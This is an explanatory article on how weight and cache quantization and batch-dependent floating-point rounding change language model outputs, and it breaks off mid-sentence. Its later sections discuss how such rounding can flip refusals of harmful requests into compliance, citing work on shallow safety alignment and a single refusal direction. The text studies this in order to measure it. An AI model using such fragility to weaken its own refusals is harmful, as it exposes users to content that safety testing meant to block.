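# How quantization and numerical nondeterminism at inference change the consistency and safety behaviour of language models

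## How a served model computes an answer, and where rounding enters

Quantization stores the numbers inside a neural network in fewer bits by rounding each to one of a small set of levels. Companies that run large language models quantize them because numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory and move through a chip faster. Numerical nondeterminism means that the same model, given the same text, can compute slightly different numbers on different occasions, because computers round as they add and a busy server does not always add in the same order. Either effect is usually tiny in any single number. But a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the pieces before it, so a tiny early difference can lead to a different answer.

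This matters for safety because a model may pass its safety tests in one numerical setup and then run for users in another. Researchers have mostly measured refusal, where the model declines to do what the user asked. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Most of the evidence comes from open models, many of them small, whose weights anyone can download and round again.

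### From a prompt to the next token

*Inside vLLM*, by Gordic, describes how a server running vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, processes a user's question. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The request then waits in a queue until a scheduler picks it for the next step of computation.

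The model is a transformer, which *FlowPrefill* (2026) describes as a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Every token enters the stack as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is the part that moves information from one token to another. In the notation of Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAlloc*, lightly simplified, a layer multiplies the vector $h_t$ of token $t$ by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

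$$q_t = W^Q h_t, \qquad k_t = W^K h_t, \qquad v_t = W^V h_t$$

The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The layer then combines the query with the keys $K$ and values $V$ of all tokens up to and including $t$:

$$o_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. For each key, the product $q_t K^\top$ multiplies the query and the key coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, and the output $o_t$ is the average of the values, weighted by those fractions. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

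After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into logits: a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are two common ways to get from logits to a choice. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling first converts the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

and then draws a token at random. The temperature $T$ controls how much the draw favours high scores, and as it falls towards 0 the draw turns into the greedy choice, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0". The server appends the chosen token to the text and goes through the whole stack again, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

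Greedy decoding has no random step, so with exact arithmetic the same prompt would give the same answer every time. A refusal is also a sequence of tokens that the server picks from logits, and no separate mechanism produces it unless the operator adds a filter.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

The server computes a reply in two phases. In prefill, it passes all the prompt's tokens through the model at once and picks the reply's first token. In decode, it generates the rest one token at a time.

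Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Because a token attends only backwards, later text cannot change those keys and values, so the server can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, states that the attention work for a reply of $n$ tokens grows as $n^3$ without a cache and as $n^2$ with one.

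During prefill, the chip reads the weights from memory and applies them to hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens, but during decode it has to read all the same weights to produce a single token per request. Operators therefore process many requests together as a batch, so that one read of the weights serves them all. By the textbook's estimate, a batch on Google's TPU v5e chip needs about 240 tokens before arithmetic rather than memory traffic limits the speed of the matrix products. In vLLM, requests can join and leave the batch after every step, so a user's question shares its computation with whatever other people are asking, and the batch size can change from one token to the next.

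vLLM can split the prefill of a long prompt into chunks so that it does not delay other requests. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier request, vLLM can also reuse the stored keys and values for that text, which is called prefix caching. Gordic explains that the server divides the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a hash, a short identifier, from each full block and the blocks before it. If the hash matches a stored one, the server takes the block from the cache. Prefix caching was on by default in the August 2025 code that he analysed. It saves the most computation in chatbots, where each turn repeats the whole conversation so far and every conversation may open with the same instructions. Whether a block is still in memory depends on which other requests have needed the space since.

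### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most of the numbers in this process in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. A number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa:

$$x = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent} - \text{bias}} \times 1.\text{mantissa}$$

Every format has one sign bit, along with exponent and mantissa bits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give a finer spacing between neighbouring numbers. The exponent bias is a constant that allows for negative exponents. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the bit layouts of FP32, FP16, BF16 and E4M3, one of the two 8-bit formats. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defines both 8-bit formats. It recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate vectors produced as a request passes through the layers) and E5M2 for the gradients used in training.

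| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |

BF16 has become the de facto standard for running language models, according to *ZipServ* (2026). It has the range of FP32 at half the size, so large values rarely overflow, but it has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16. When a study of quantization compares a model with its "full-precision" original, the original is usually in BF16 or FP16, which already rounds numbers coarsely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004 but FP16 and BF16 both round to exactly 1.

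The gaps between representable numbers also double each time the exponent increases by one. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

To add two floating-point numbers, a processor aligns the smaller one with the exponent of the larger, adds them, and rounds the result to the nearest number the format can represent. Because the processor rounds after each addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$.

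Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition, which is easiest to see in decimals. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a toy format with three significant digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, has too many digits. Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which rounds to 1270. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, which needs no rounding, and adding that to 1230 gives 1276.8, which rounds to 1280.

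$$(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 = 1270 \qquad\qquad 1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) = 1280$$

Neither order is wrong. The true sum is 1276.8, so the second result is closer, but each addition followed the rules.

The same thing happens in the formats that models use. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If 1 comes first, each small number is less than half that gap and is rounded away, so the total is 1. In FP32 the two orders agree. Cancellation can make the error much larger. Badash and colleagues add 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16. Adding from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which FP16 cannot represent and rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0.

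Longer sums have more possible results, depending on the order of addition. Thinking Machines summed eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. The differences were around 10⁻¹⁶ or smaller because the program used a 64-bit format. A language model adds much longer lists of numbers in much less precise formats. Each coordinate of a query, key or value is a sum of thousands of products, as are many other values in the model.

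The matrix units in NVIDIA's graphics processors reduce this rounding error somewhat by taking BF16 inputs but keeping the running total in FP32. The total is still rounded many times, and the software usually rounds it back to BF16 before the next operation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the worst-case error of such a sum grows with the number of accumulation steps, and that the libraries that compute matrix products choose among many ways of grouping the terms.

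### Quantization

BF16 takes two bytes per number, so a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes. At four bits per weight it would take about 4. Most quantization to so few bits uses whole numbers and a conversion factor. For a number $x$, a scale $s$ and a whole-number zero point $z$, the stored integer $q$ and the recovered value $\hat{x}$ are

$$q = \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q - z)$$

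*BitLLM* (2026) gives the formula in this form. The scale is the step between neighbouring levels, and the zero point shifts the grid so that a real zero lands exactly on a level. Clipping moves any value beyond the grid to the nearest end level. Four bits allow 16 levels and two bits allow only 4, as *OneComp* (2026) illustrates. When values are spread evenly around zero, as weights tend to be, engineers often fix $z = 0$ and set the scale from the largest magnitude, $s = \max|x| / (2^{b-1} - 1)$ for $b$ bits.

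As long as nothing gets clipped, the error cannot exceed half a step:

$$|x - \hat{x}| \le \frac{s}{2}$$

Taneja and Shingvi (2025), in *GPU-Accelerated INT8 Quantization for KV Cache Compression in Large Language Models*, checked the bound on 8-bit integers. With inputs between −1 and 1, the scale is 1/127, and the largest error they measured was 0.00394, half the scale. A smaller scale would reduce the rounding error, but more values would fall outside the representable range and be clipped. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) treats the choice of scale as a trade-off between rounding error and clipping error.

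The largest number in a set fixes the scale for the whole set, so the rounding error depends heavily on which numbers share a scale. If weights with a largest magnitude of 0.7 are stored in four bits, with levels from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.1 and a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3. Adding one weight of 7.0 to the set raises the scale to 1, and the weight of 0.26 then rounds to 0, as does every other weight below 0.5 in magnitude.

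The simplest option is a single scale for a whole tensor (an entire matrix or block of numbers). It takes almost no storage and can work well at 8 bits. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models*, a 2025 survey, cites a method that reduced two models of about 175 billion weights to 8 bits this way, with a loss of less than 1% in average accuracy. A finer option is one scale per channel. A channel is one coordinate of a key, value or activation vector, and for a weight matrix the term usually means a row or column. A format can also divide each channel into groups, typically of 32 to 128 numbers according to *BitLLM*, and give each group its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit of storage per weight, and one for every 32 weights adds half a bit. Activations and cache entries can also have one scale per token. According to the same 2025 survey, engineers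 often combine these options, with per-channel scales for weights and per-token or per-group scales for activations, whose range changes with the input.

Quantization to FP8 also uses a scale, but the levels are floating-point numbers, so they are close together near zero and far apart at the largest values. The rounding error is still at most half a step, where a step is now the gap between neighbouring levels at that point. In the E4M3 format, this limits the error to about 6% of the number itself, except for the very smallest values. vLLM's documentation page *Quantized KV Cache* describes how this works for cached keys and values. An operator can use one scale per tensor or one per attention head, and can estimate the scales from sample text. Without that calibration, every scale is 1 and the server rounds each key and value coordinate to the nearest FP8 number, so a key coordinate of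 3.3 becomes 3.25.

### Why operators compress the cache

The weights take up the same space however many people use the model. The KV cache grows with every token of every active request. For a standard transformer its size in bytes is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Many models share each key and value among several queries, so the number of KV heads can be smaller than the number of query heads. Raschka, whose online gallery compares model architectures, works through Qwen3 8B, an open model with 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. In BF16, each token adds

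$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes}$$

or 144 KiB. A single request of 32,768 tokens then needs 4.5 GiB, and four such requests need more memory than the model's weights.

Storing the KV cache in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. It also speeds up decode, since the chip reads a large part of the cache for every new token. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues measured the speedup on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They sent 150 requests, eight at a time, each with about 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. With the cache and the attention arithmetic in FP8 instead of BF16, the server produced 14.9% more tokens per second.

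Some newer designs need far less cache. Raschka puts the part of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's cache that grows with the text at about 3 KiB per token in BF16. DeepSeek reports 890 bytes per token because it stores these entries in a 4-bit format, so there is evidently still an incentive to round a smaller cache.

### Four sources of error

Rounding can change the logits through the order of addition, the reuse of cached keys and values, rounded weights, and a rounded cache.

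Most matrix multiplication programs lack batch invariance, the property that a request's numbers do not depend on the size of its batch. The server may therefore add the terms of a sum in a different order when a different number of requests share the batch. Cached keys and values can also differ in their last digits from freshly computed ones, because the server may have computed them in a different batch or in chunks of a different length. Both the order of addition and the cached values can vary between two identical requests sent a second apart to the same machine.

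The operator rounds the weights once, when making a particular quantized copy of the model, or build. Every request to that build uses the same rounded weights, so the weight error stays fixed, although sums involving those weights still depend on the order of addition. Rounding the cache introduces a new error with each new text, because the server rounds the keys and values it computes for that request. The rounding rule is fixed, so identical keys and scales give identical results. But if the order of addition changes a key slightly and moves it across the midpoint between two levels, rounding turns that small difference into a full step.

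## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

A rounding error changes the reply only if it changes which token the server picks. Under greedy decoding, that depends on the gap between the top two tokens' scores and on how much the error changes that gap.

### The margin condition

Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the logits of the two highest-scoring tokens before the error. The top-two margin is $m = \ell_1 - \ell_2$. If the error adds $\delta_1$ to the first logit and $\delta_2$ to the second, the runner-up overtakes the leader when

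$$\delta_2 - \delta_1 > m$$

This change of token is called a token flip. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the same condition for the options of a multiple-choice question, and adds a guarantee that the top choice stays the same if every score moves by less than half the margin. Only the difference between the changes to the leading and runner-up logits matters, so an error that raises every logit by 3 has no effect. With a margin of 0.5, lowering the leader by 0.2 and raising the runner-up by 0.2 preserves their order, but changing each by 0.3 reverses it.

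At temperature 1, the most probable token is $e^m$ times as probable as the runner-up, where the margin $m$ is the difference between their logits. When these two tokens share nearly all the probability, a 60–40 split corresponds to a margin of about 0.4, and a 99–1 split to about 4.6.

BF16 is so coarse that the top two tokens sometimes have exactly the same logit, and moving one of those logits to the next representable value in either direction then decides which token is chosen. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that BF16 logits lie on a grid of values spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. The top two tokens tied at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%.

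### How large the numerical changes are

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary when only the other requests in the batch change. They tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights on three NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei, with each run in BF16 on a single processor. For each combination, they ran each of ten exam questions 50 times in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, filling the rest of the batch with other questions. They stopped comparing at the first token where any run diverged, so that the probabilities compared at each position followed the same text.

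About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. But these figures cover the ten likeliest candidates at every step, most of which have almost no chance of being selected. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 changed substantially, and by similar amounts throughout that range.

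The logits themselves varied about equally at all probabilities. The difference comes from the softmax. With two candidates, the leader's probability $p$ depends only on the margin, and a small change in the margin changes it by

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta m$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 when the leading token has 99% of the probability. The same numerical noise therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much at an even split.

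The pattern hardly differed between processors or models, and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion weights, gave similar results. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in repeatability mainly because some are more often uncertain or write longer answers. They suggest that one run, with its token probabilities recorded, could indicate how sensitive a model is. They used only English questions from one exam benchmark, so for chat and harmful requests this is a reasonable hypothesis that they did not test.

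*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measures the noise in logits and counts the flips it causes. The experiment ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the results at 32,640 positions.

| Format | Standard deviation of the numerical change | Flips in 32,640 positions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0 | 0% |
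| FP16 | 0.0105 | 45 | 0.14% |
| BF16 | 0.0837 | 320 | 0.98% |

BF16's steps are eight times as wide as FP16's, and its noise was also about eight times as large. In BF16, 99.9% of the changes were no larger than 0.375. A shift of that size in the margin can reverse a split between two candidates only if the split is about 59–41 or closer. Flips happened where the model was uncertain because the margins there were small. The noise at those positions was no larger than elsewhere and, if anything, slightly smaller.

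The two studies differ slightly on the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues saw the variation grow as batch size rose from 2 to 16, whereas the Qwen experiment gave identical statistics at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64.

### From one token to a whole reply

A reply stays identical only if no token in it flips. If each token flips with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a reply of $n$ tokens survives unchanged is

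$$(1-p)^n$$

At 0.1% per token, about 37% of 1,000-token replies stay identical.

| Flip risk per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.01% | practically 0% |

The BF16 rate measured on Qwen2.5-0.5B is close to the bottom row. Larger models are usually more certain of their next token, so that row is probably too pessimistic for most models people use. The formula's assumption of independence is also only an approximation. Felicio found that disagreements between a model and its compressed copy occur in clusters, and for a given average rate, clustering tends to leave more replies unchanged than the formula predicts. Even with both corrections, a risk too small to notice in a one-word answer can affect most long answers.

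After the first flip, the two replies no longer share a context. If one run writes "The" and the other "A", a later difference may come from the new wording rather than from further rounding error. Counting every mismatched token in the finished replies would therefore count the consequences of one flip as hundreds of separate flips. Researchers avoid this by stopping at the first divergence, as Fu's group did, or by teacher forcing, which means feeding both versions the same fixed text and comparing their preferred next token at each position. Teacher forcing gives a flip rate unaffected by earlier flips, but it cannot show how a reply would have continued after a flip.

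Many flips change only the wording, and the two replies make the same point. A flip matters more when software acts on the text. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a customer-support agent, a language model that can call tools such as an account lookup or a refund. One run might check the account first, and another might pass the case to a human. The tool's result then goes into the model's context, so the next step starts from different information as well as different wording. This is an illustration, and they did not measure how often it happens.

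### Why a fixed seed does not protect sampled output

Sampling uses pseudorandom numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed produces the same numbers, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that it produces the same reply only if the weights, context, decoding settings and numerical environment are also the same.

In the simplest method of sampling, the server lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose token A has probability 0.70, token B has 0.30, and the random number is 0.695. The server picks A. If rounding lowers A's probability to 0.69, the boundary between the tokens moves below 0.695 and the server picks B, even though the same seed produced the same random number.

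Greedy decoding would have chosen A both times, since a 69–31 split is far from a tie. Sampling with a fixed seed can therefore pick a different token at many points where greedy decoding would not. In this example the chance of that is one in a hundred, which is exactly the change in A's probability. Fu's measurements suggest that such changes are largest in the middle range of probabilities, where more than one token has a substantial chance of being sampled.

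### Predicting which decisions quantization flips

Quantizing the weights also shifts the margins, usually by much more than changing the order of addition does. Felicio tested whether simple theory could predict the number of flips. The test used teacher forcing on 19 open models, which had 1 to 72 billion weights, and on 802 altered copies of them. Some copies had weights rounded to between 3 and 8 bits. Others had a rounded KV cache, deleted weights, missing layers or added random noise.

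The theory is a first-order one, meaning that it assumes small errors. If the error shifts a margin by $\Delta m$, only tokens with a margin below $|\Delta m|$ can flip, and only if the shift is towards the runner-up. Errors should push margins down about as often as up. If $\rho$ is the density of margins near zero, the share of tokens per unit of margin, then

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$$

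where $\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$ is the average size of the shift. With $\rho = 0.1$ and an average shift of 0.1, half a percent of tokens flip. In Felicio's data the measured rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted one, taking the median for each collection of text, and a median of 50.4% of the shifts at fragile positions were downward. The Qwen experiment fits as well, although its noise came from batching: eight times the noise gave about seven times the flips.

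Engineers usually report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a quantized copy's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, averaged over tokens. For small errors, KL grows with the square of the error while flips grow in proportion to it, so halving the KL removes only about 30% of the flips. Felicio instead recommends total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in the token probabilities. The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. When two copies came from different models and texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%.

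The small-error theory fails when errors are large. At two bits per weight, 94% to 100% of the decisions flipped, so the disturbance was no longer small. Even at moderate errors, a third token sometimes overtakes the top two, and a count based on only those two misses this. The near-equality with total variation is also an empirical pattern that can weaken. On computer code, the ratio for one new model, Mistral-Nemo, fell to 0.91. None of these statistics measures how flips affect accuracy. Two copies of Gemma-3-4B, altered by different methods of deleting weights, had nearly the same flip rate, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 33.3 points in one and rose by 4.8 in the other.

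A flip rate says how many decisions will change. To say which ones, *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) uses reward models, which score candidate answers so that a program can pick the better one. It treats the error in a margin as a bell-shaped random variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The risk is 50% at a margin of zero and 2.3% at $2\sigma$. The value of $\sigma$ comes from comparing the two versions' scores, without fitting anything to the flips. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. The curve is better at locating flips than at counting them, and in four further tests it predicted too many.

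The share of decisions in that window varies widely between models. Among three chat models acting as judges, Qwen2.5-7B had 33% of its comparisons within $2\sigma$, and 6.4% of its decisions flipped. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B had 90% of its comparisons within $2\sigma$, and 37.6% of its decisions flipped.

Coarser rounding can change even answers that the original model gave with high confidence. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested several builds of Clef-flash, a model that answers questions by choosing among set options. The original gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. These questions accounted for all the changed answers in one 8-bit build and 98% in the other, but only 90% and 86% in the two 4-bit builds. One of the 4-bit builds changed an answer that the original had given with 96.9% confidence, but it changed only 11 of the 18,125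 answers that the original had given with at least 90% confidence.

Researchers disagree on how rounding changes the margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, found that margins shrink roughly linearly, and used that pattern to predict flips in 16 models. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) did not find this shrinkage in its model, whose margins shifted by a constant amount. That model is a 421-million-weight encoder, which reads a question with its options and decides in a single pass, so the result may not carry over to models that write text. Still, a rule fitted to one kind of model needs checking before it is applied to another.

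When a rounding difference flips a token choice with a thin margin, the runner-up is the token most likely to be chosen instead. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) uses this to explain why quantized agents mostly repeat mistakes that the original already made. Their failures had a correlation of 0.97 with the original's, and only 0.18% were new. Gemma 4, for example, already tended to call plausible tools that did not exist, and quantization made it do so more often. By the same logic, the harmful requests that a model is most likely to start answering after quantization should be those that the original came close to answering.

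### Churn and shift

A safety test usually reports a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The rate can stay the same while the answers to many individual requests change. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model and to its quantized copy:

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 740 | 60 |
| **Original complies** | 60 | 140 |

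Both versions refuse 800 requests, so the shift (the net change in the refusal rate) is zero. The churn (the share of requests whose label differs) is 12%. A tester who looked only at the refusal rate would call the two versions equivalent, even though the copy answers 60 harmful requests that the original refused.

Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues made this point about compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) and proposed counting flips alongside accuracy. Felicio notes that Xu and colleagues defined a similar measure for an older kind of language model in 2021.

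In real evaluations, too, many answers can change while accuracy barely moves. When *The Vulnerability Window* compared Qwen2.5-7B with a 4-bit copy, 6.37% of its decisions changed, but 96 changed from wrong to right and 94 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by 0.07 points. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three small decision models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions each. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, while 948 to 1,240 answers changed in each direction. For the largest of the three models, switching inference software at the same precision also changed about 0.8% of top choices, as many as the 8-bit rounding did.

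Churn causes no shift only if the flips in each direction balance, and they may not. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of them by a thin margin, and complies with the other 100, 20 of them by a thin margin. An error that flips 30% of the thin-margin cases on both sides turns 30 refusals into compliance and 6 cases of compliance into refusals, so the refusal rate falls by 2.4 points. The rate falls even though the error favours neither side, because more refusals than compliances had thin margins. A fixed weight error can also favour one side, which would add to the shift.

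### Why refusal may be exposed

Refusal appears to depend heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) compared chat models with their base models and found that safety training had changed token probabilities mostly at the start of the reply. Base models usually went on to refuse when the researchers forced them to begin with a refusal phrase, and safety-trained models often continued a harmful answer that the researchers had started for them.

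A single early flip could therefore decide the outcome, while the same flip a few hundred tokens later might only change the wording. But the finding comes from deliberately forced openings, and does not show that rounding often produces them. A short opening also offers few chances for a flip. At 0.1% per token, the risk over five tokens is about 0.5%. The risk also depends on the margin between refusal and compliance at those tokens. If a model gives refusal a 99% probability and compliance 1%, the batching noise measured on Qwen2.5-0.5B is far too small to reverse their order, but a borderline request may leave the two nearly equal. Even then, a flip may only change how the refusal is worded, for example from "I'm sorry" to "I can't". Models that write out long reasoning before they answer may be more exposed, because they can generate thousands of tokens before a refusal, and a flip at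 any of them could change the reasoning that leads to it.

A second reason for concern is that refusal can depend largely on a single direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this direction in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. When they removed the direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

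If refusal depends so heavily on one direction, an error along it could weaken refusal while leaving most other abilities alone. But rounding errors are not especially likely to point that way. In 4,096 dimensions, a random error's component along any given direction is only about 1/64 of its length. Felicio's measurements fit this picture, since most kinds of compression moved the top-two margins about as much as random noise of the same size. However, that study tested only mathematics problems, exam questions and encyclopedia articles. Weight errors also aren't truly random, because one build applies the same error to every request. Even a small component along the refusal direction would therefore push every request the same way.

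## Reduction order, batch size and hardware

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt sent twice to the same server can get different replies. The common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) divides its work among many threads, which finish in an unpredictable order. If the GPU adds each thread's contribution to a sum as it arrives, the order of addition changes from run to run, and the rounding changes with it. Yuan and colleagues say that thread scheduling determines the order of addition, and Fu and colleagues also name thread scheduling as a cause.

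Thinking Machines quotes Yuan's account and rejects it for the forward pass, the computation that turns a model's input into logits. Its simplest evidence is a test that multiplies the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results match bit for bit every time, although many threads run at once and every addition rounds.

The order in which threads finish matters only if a kernel (a program that carries out one operation on the GPU) uses atomic additions, where each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. Kernels in the forward pass rarely need these, because there are usually enough separate sums to give each core whole ones. When several cores share a sum, the kernel can store their partial totals and add those in a fixed order. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls unordered atomic additions uncommon in current language model inference, and *LLM-42* (Gond,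 Kamath and colleagues, 2026) states that forward-pass kernels do not use them.

Thread order does change the results of a kernel that uses atomics. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports 50 runs of a matrix product with such a kernel for each of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. In 15 of the combinations, every run gave a different result. When the kernel instead added the partial totals in a fixed order, all 50 runs gave the same result, and the kernel was slightly faster.

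### Batch size changes the method of summation

A kernel's reduction order, the order in which it adds the terms of a sum, usually depends on the shape of its input. That shape includes the number of tokens the server processes together, so the order changes with the server's load. Thinking Machines demonstrates this by multiplying one row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Each calculation gives the same answer every time, but the two answers differ by up to 1,669. The inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000 and largely cancel, so the differences inside a real model are far smaller.

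The server is deterministic in that the same requests in the same batches would produce the same replies. But each user controls only one of those requests and cannot see the others, so the replies seem to vary at random. Thinking Machines expects the same effect on servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs.

Gond and colleagues point out that most kernels add in the same order for every row of a batch and change that order only when the shape changes. With these kernels, a request's numerical results depend on how many tokens are processed together, not on what those tokens are or where the request sits among them. Batch effects therefore do not mean that other people's text leaks into a reply.

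### Normalisation, matrix products and attention

Operations that handle each number separately, such as adding two vectors, normally give the same result at any batch size. Three operations in a transformer do add up many numbers. The simplest is RMSNorm, which rescales a token's vector $x$ to a standard size before the next part of the layer uses it:

$$y_i = w_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j^2}}$$

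$D$ is the number of coordinates and the $w_i$ are learned weights. The sum runs over a single token's coordinates, so a kernel can give each token to one core and add in the same order every time. With only a few tokens in the batch, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each token's sum among several cores, which changes how the terms are grouped.

Matrix multiplication works similarly, but with more choices. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, which computes the complete sums for it. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, while one version of NVIDIA's H100 has 114 cores. To use the rest, the kernel can divide each sum of $K$ products into parts, a method called split-K. With two parts, it computes

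$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k w_k = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K/2} x_k w_k\right) + \left(\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} x_k w_k\right)$$

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tested 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts on six matrix shapes typical of decode, and each number of parts gave a different output on every shape.

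The kernel may also use a different instruction for the GPU's matrix units when the batch size changes. Each instruction processes a tile of fixed size and may add the products in a different order. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so a fast kernel uses one with a smaller tile. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use the matrix units.

These choices make sense because no fixed method would be fastest at every load. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a batch of one needs split sums to keep the GPU busy, but a batch of four already has enough rows, and splitting would only add a second round of addition. With cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library of matrix kernels, almost any change of batch size affects the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compared the first row of a product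 with the result for a batch of one. The two differed at 11 of the 12 batch sizes tested, on every matrix shape and all three GPUs.

Attention adds over the coordinates of each query and key, and then over all the earlier tokens. During decode, a request has only one new query per head, so a long conversation leaves a few cores with very long sums. Kernels therefore often divide the cached tokens among cores, a method called split-KV. If $z_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $v_j$ its value, a core that handles the set of tokens $S$ computes

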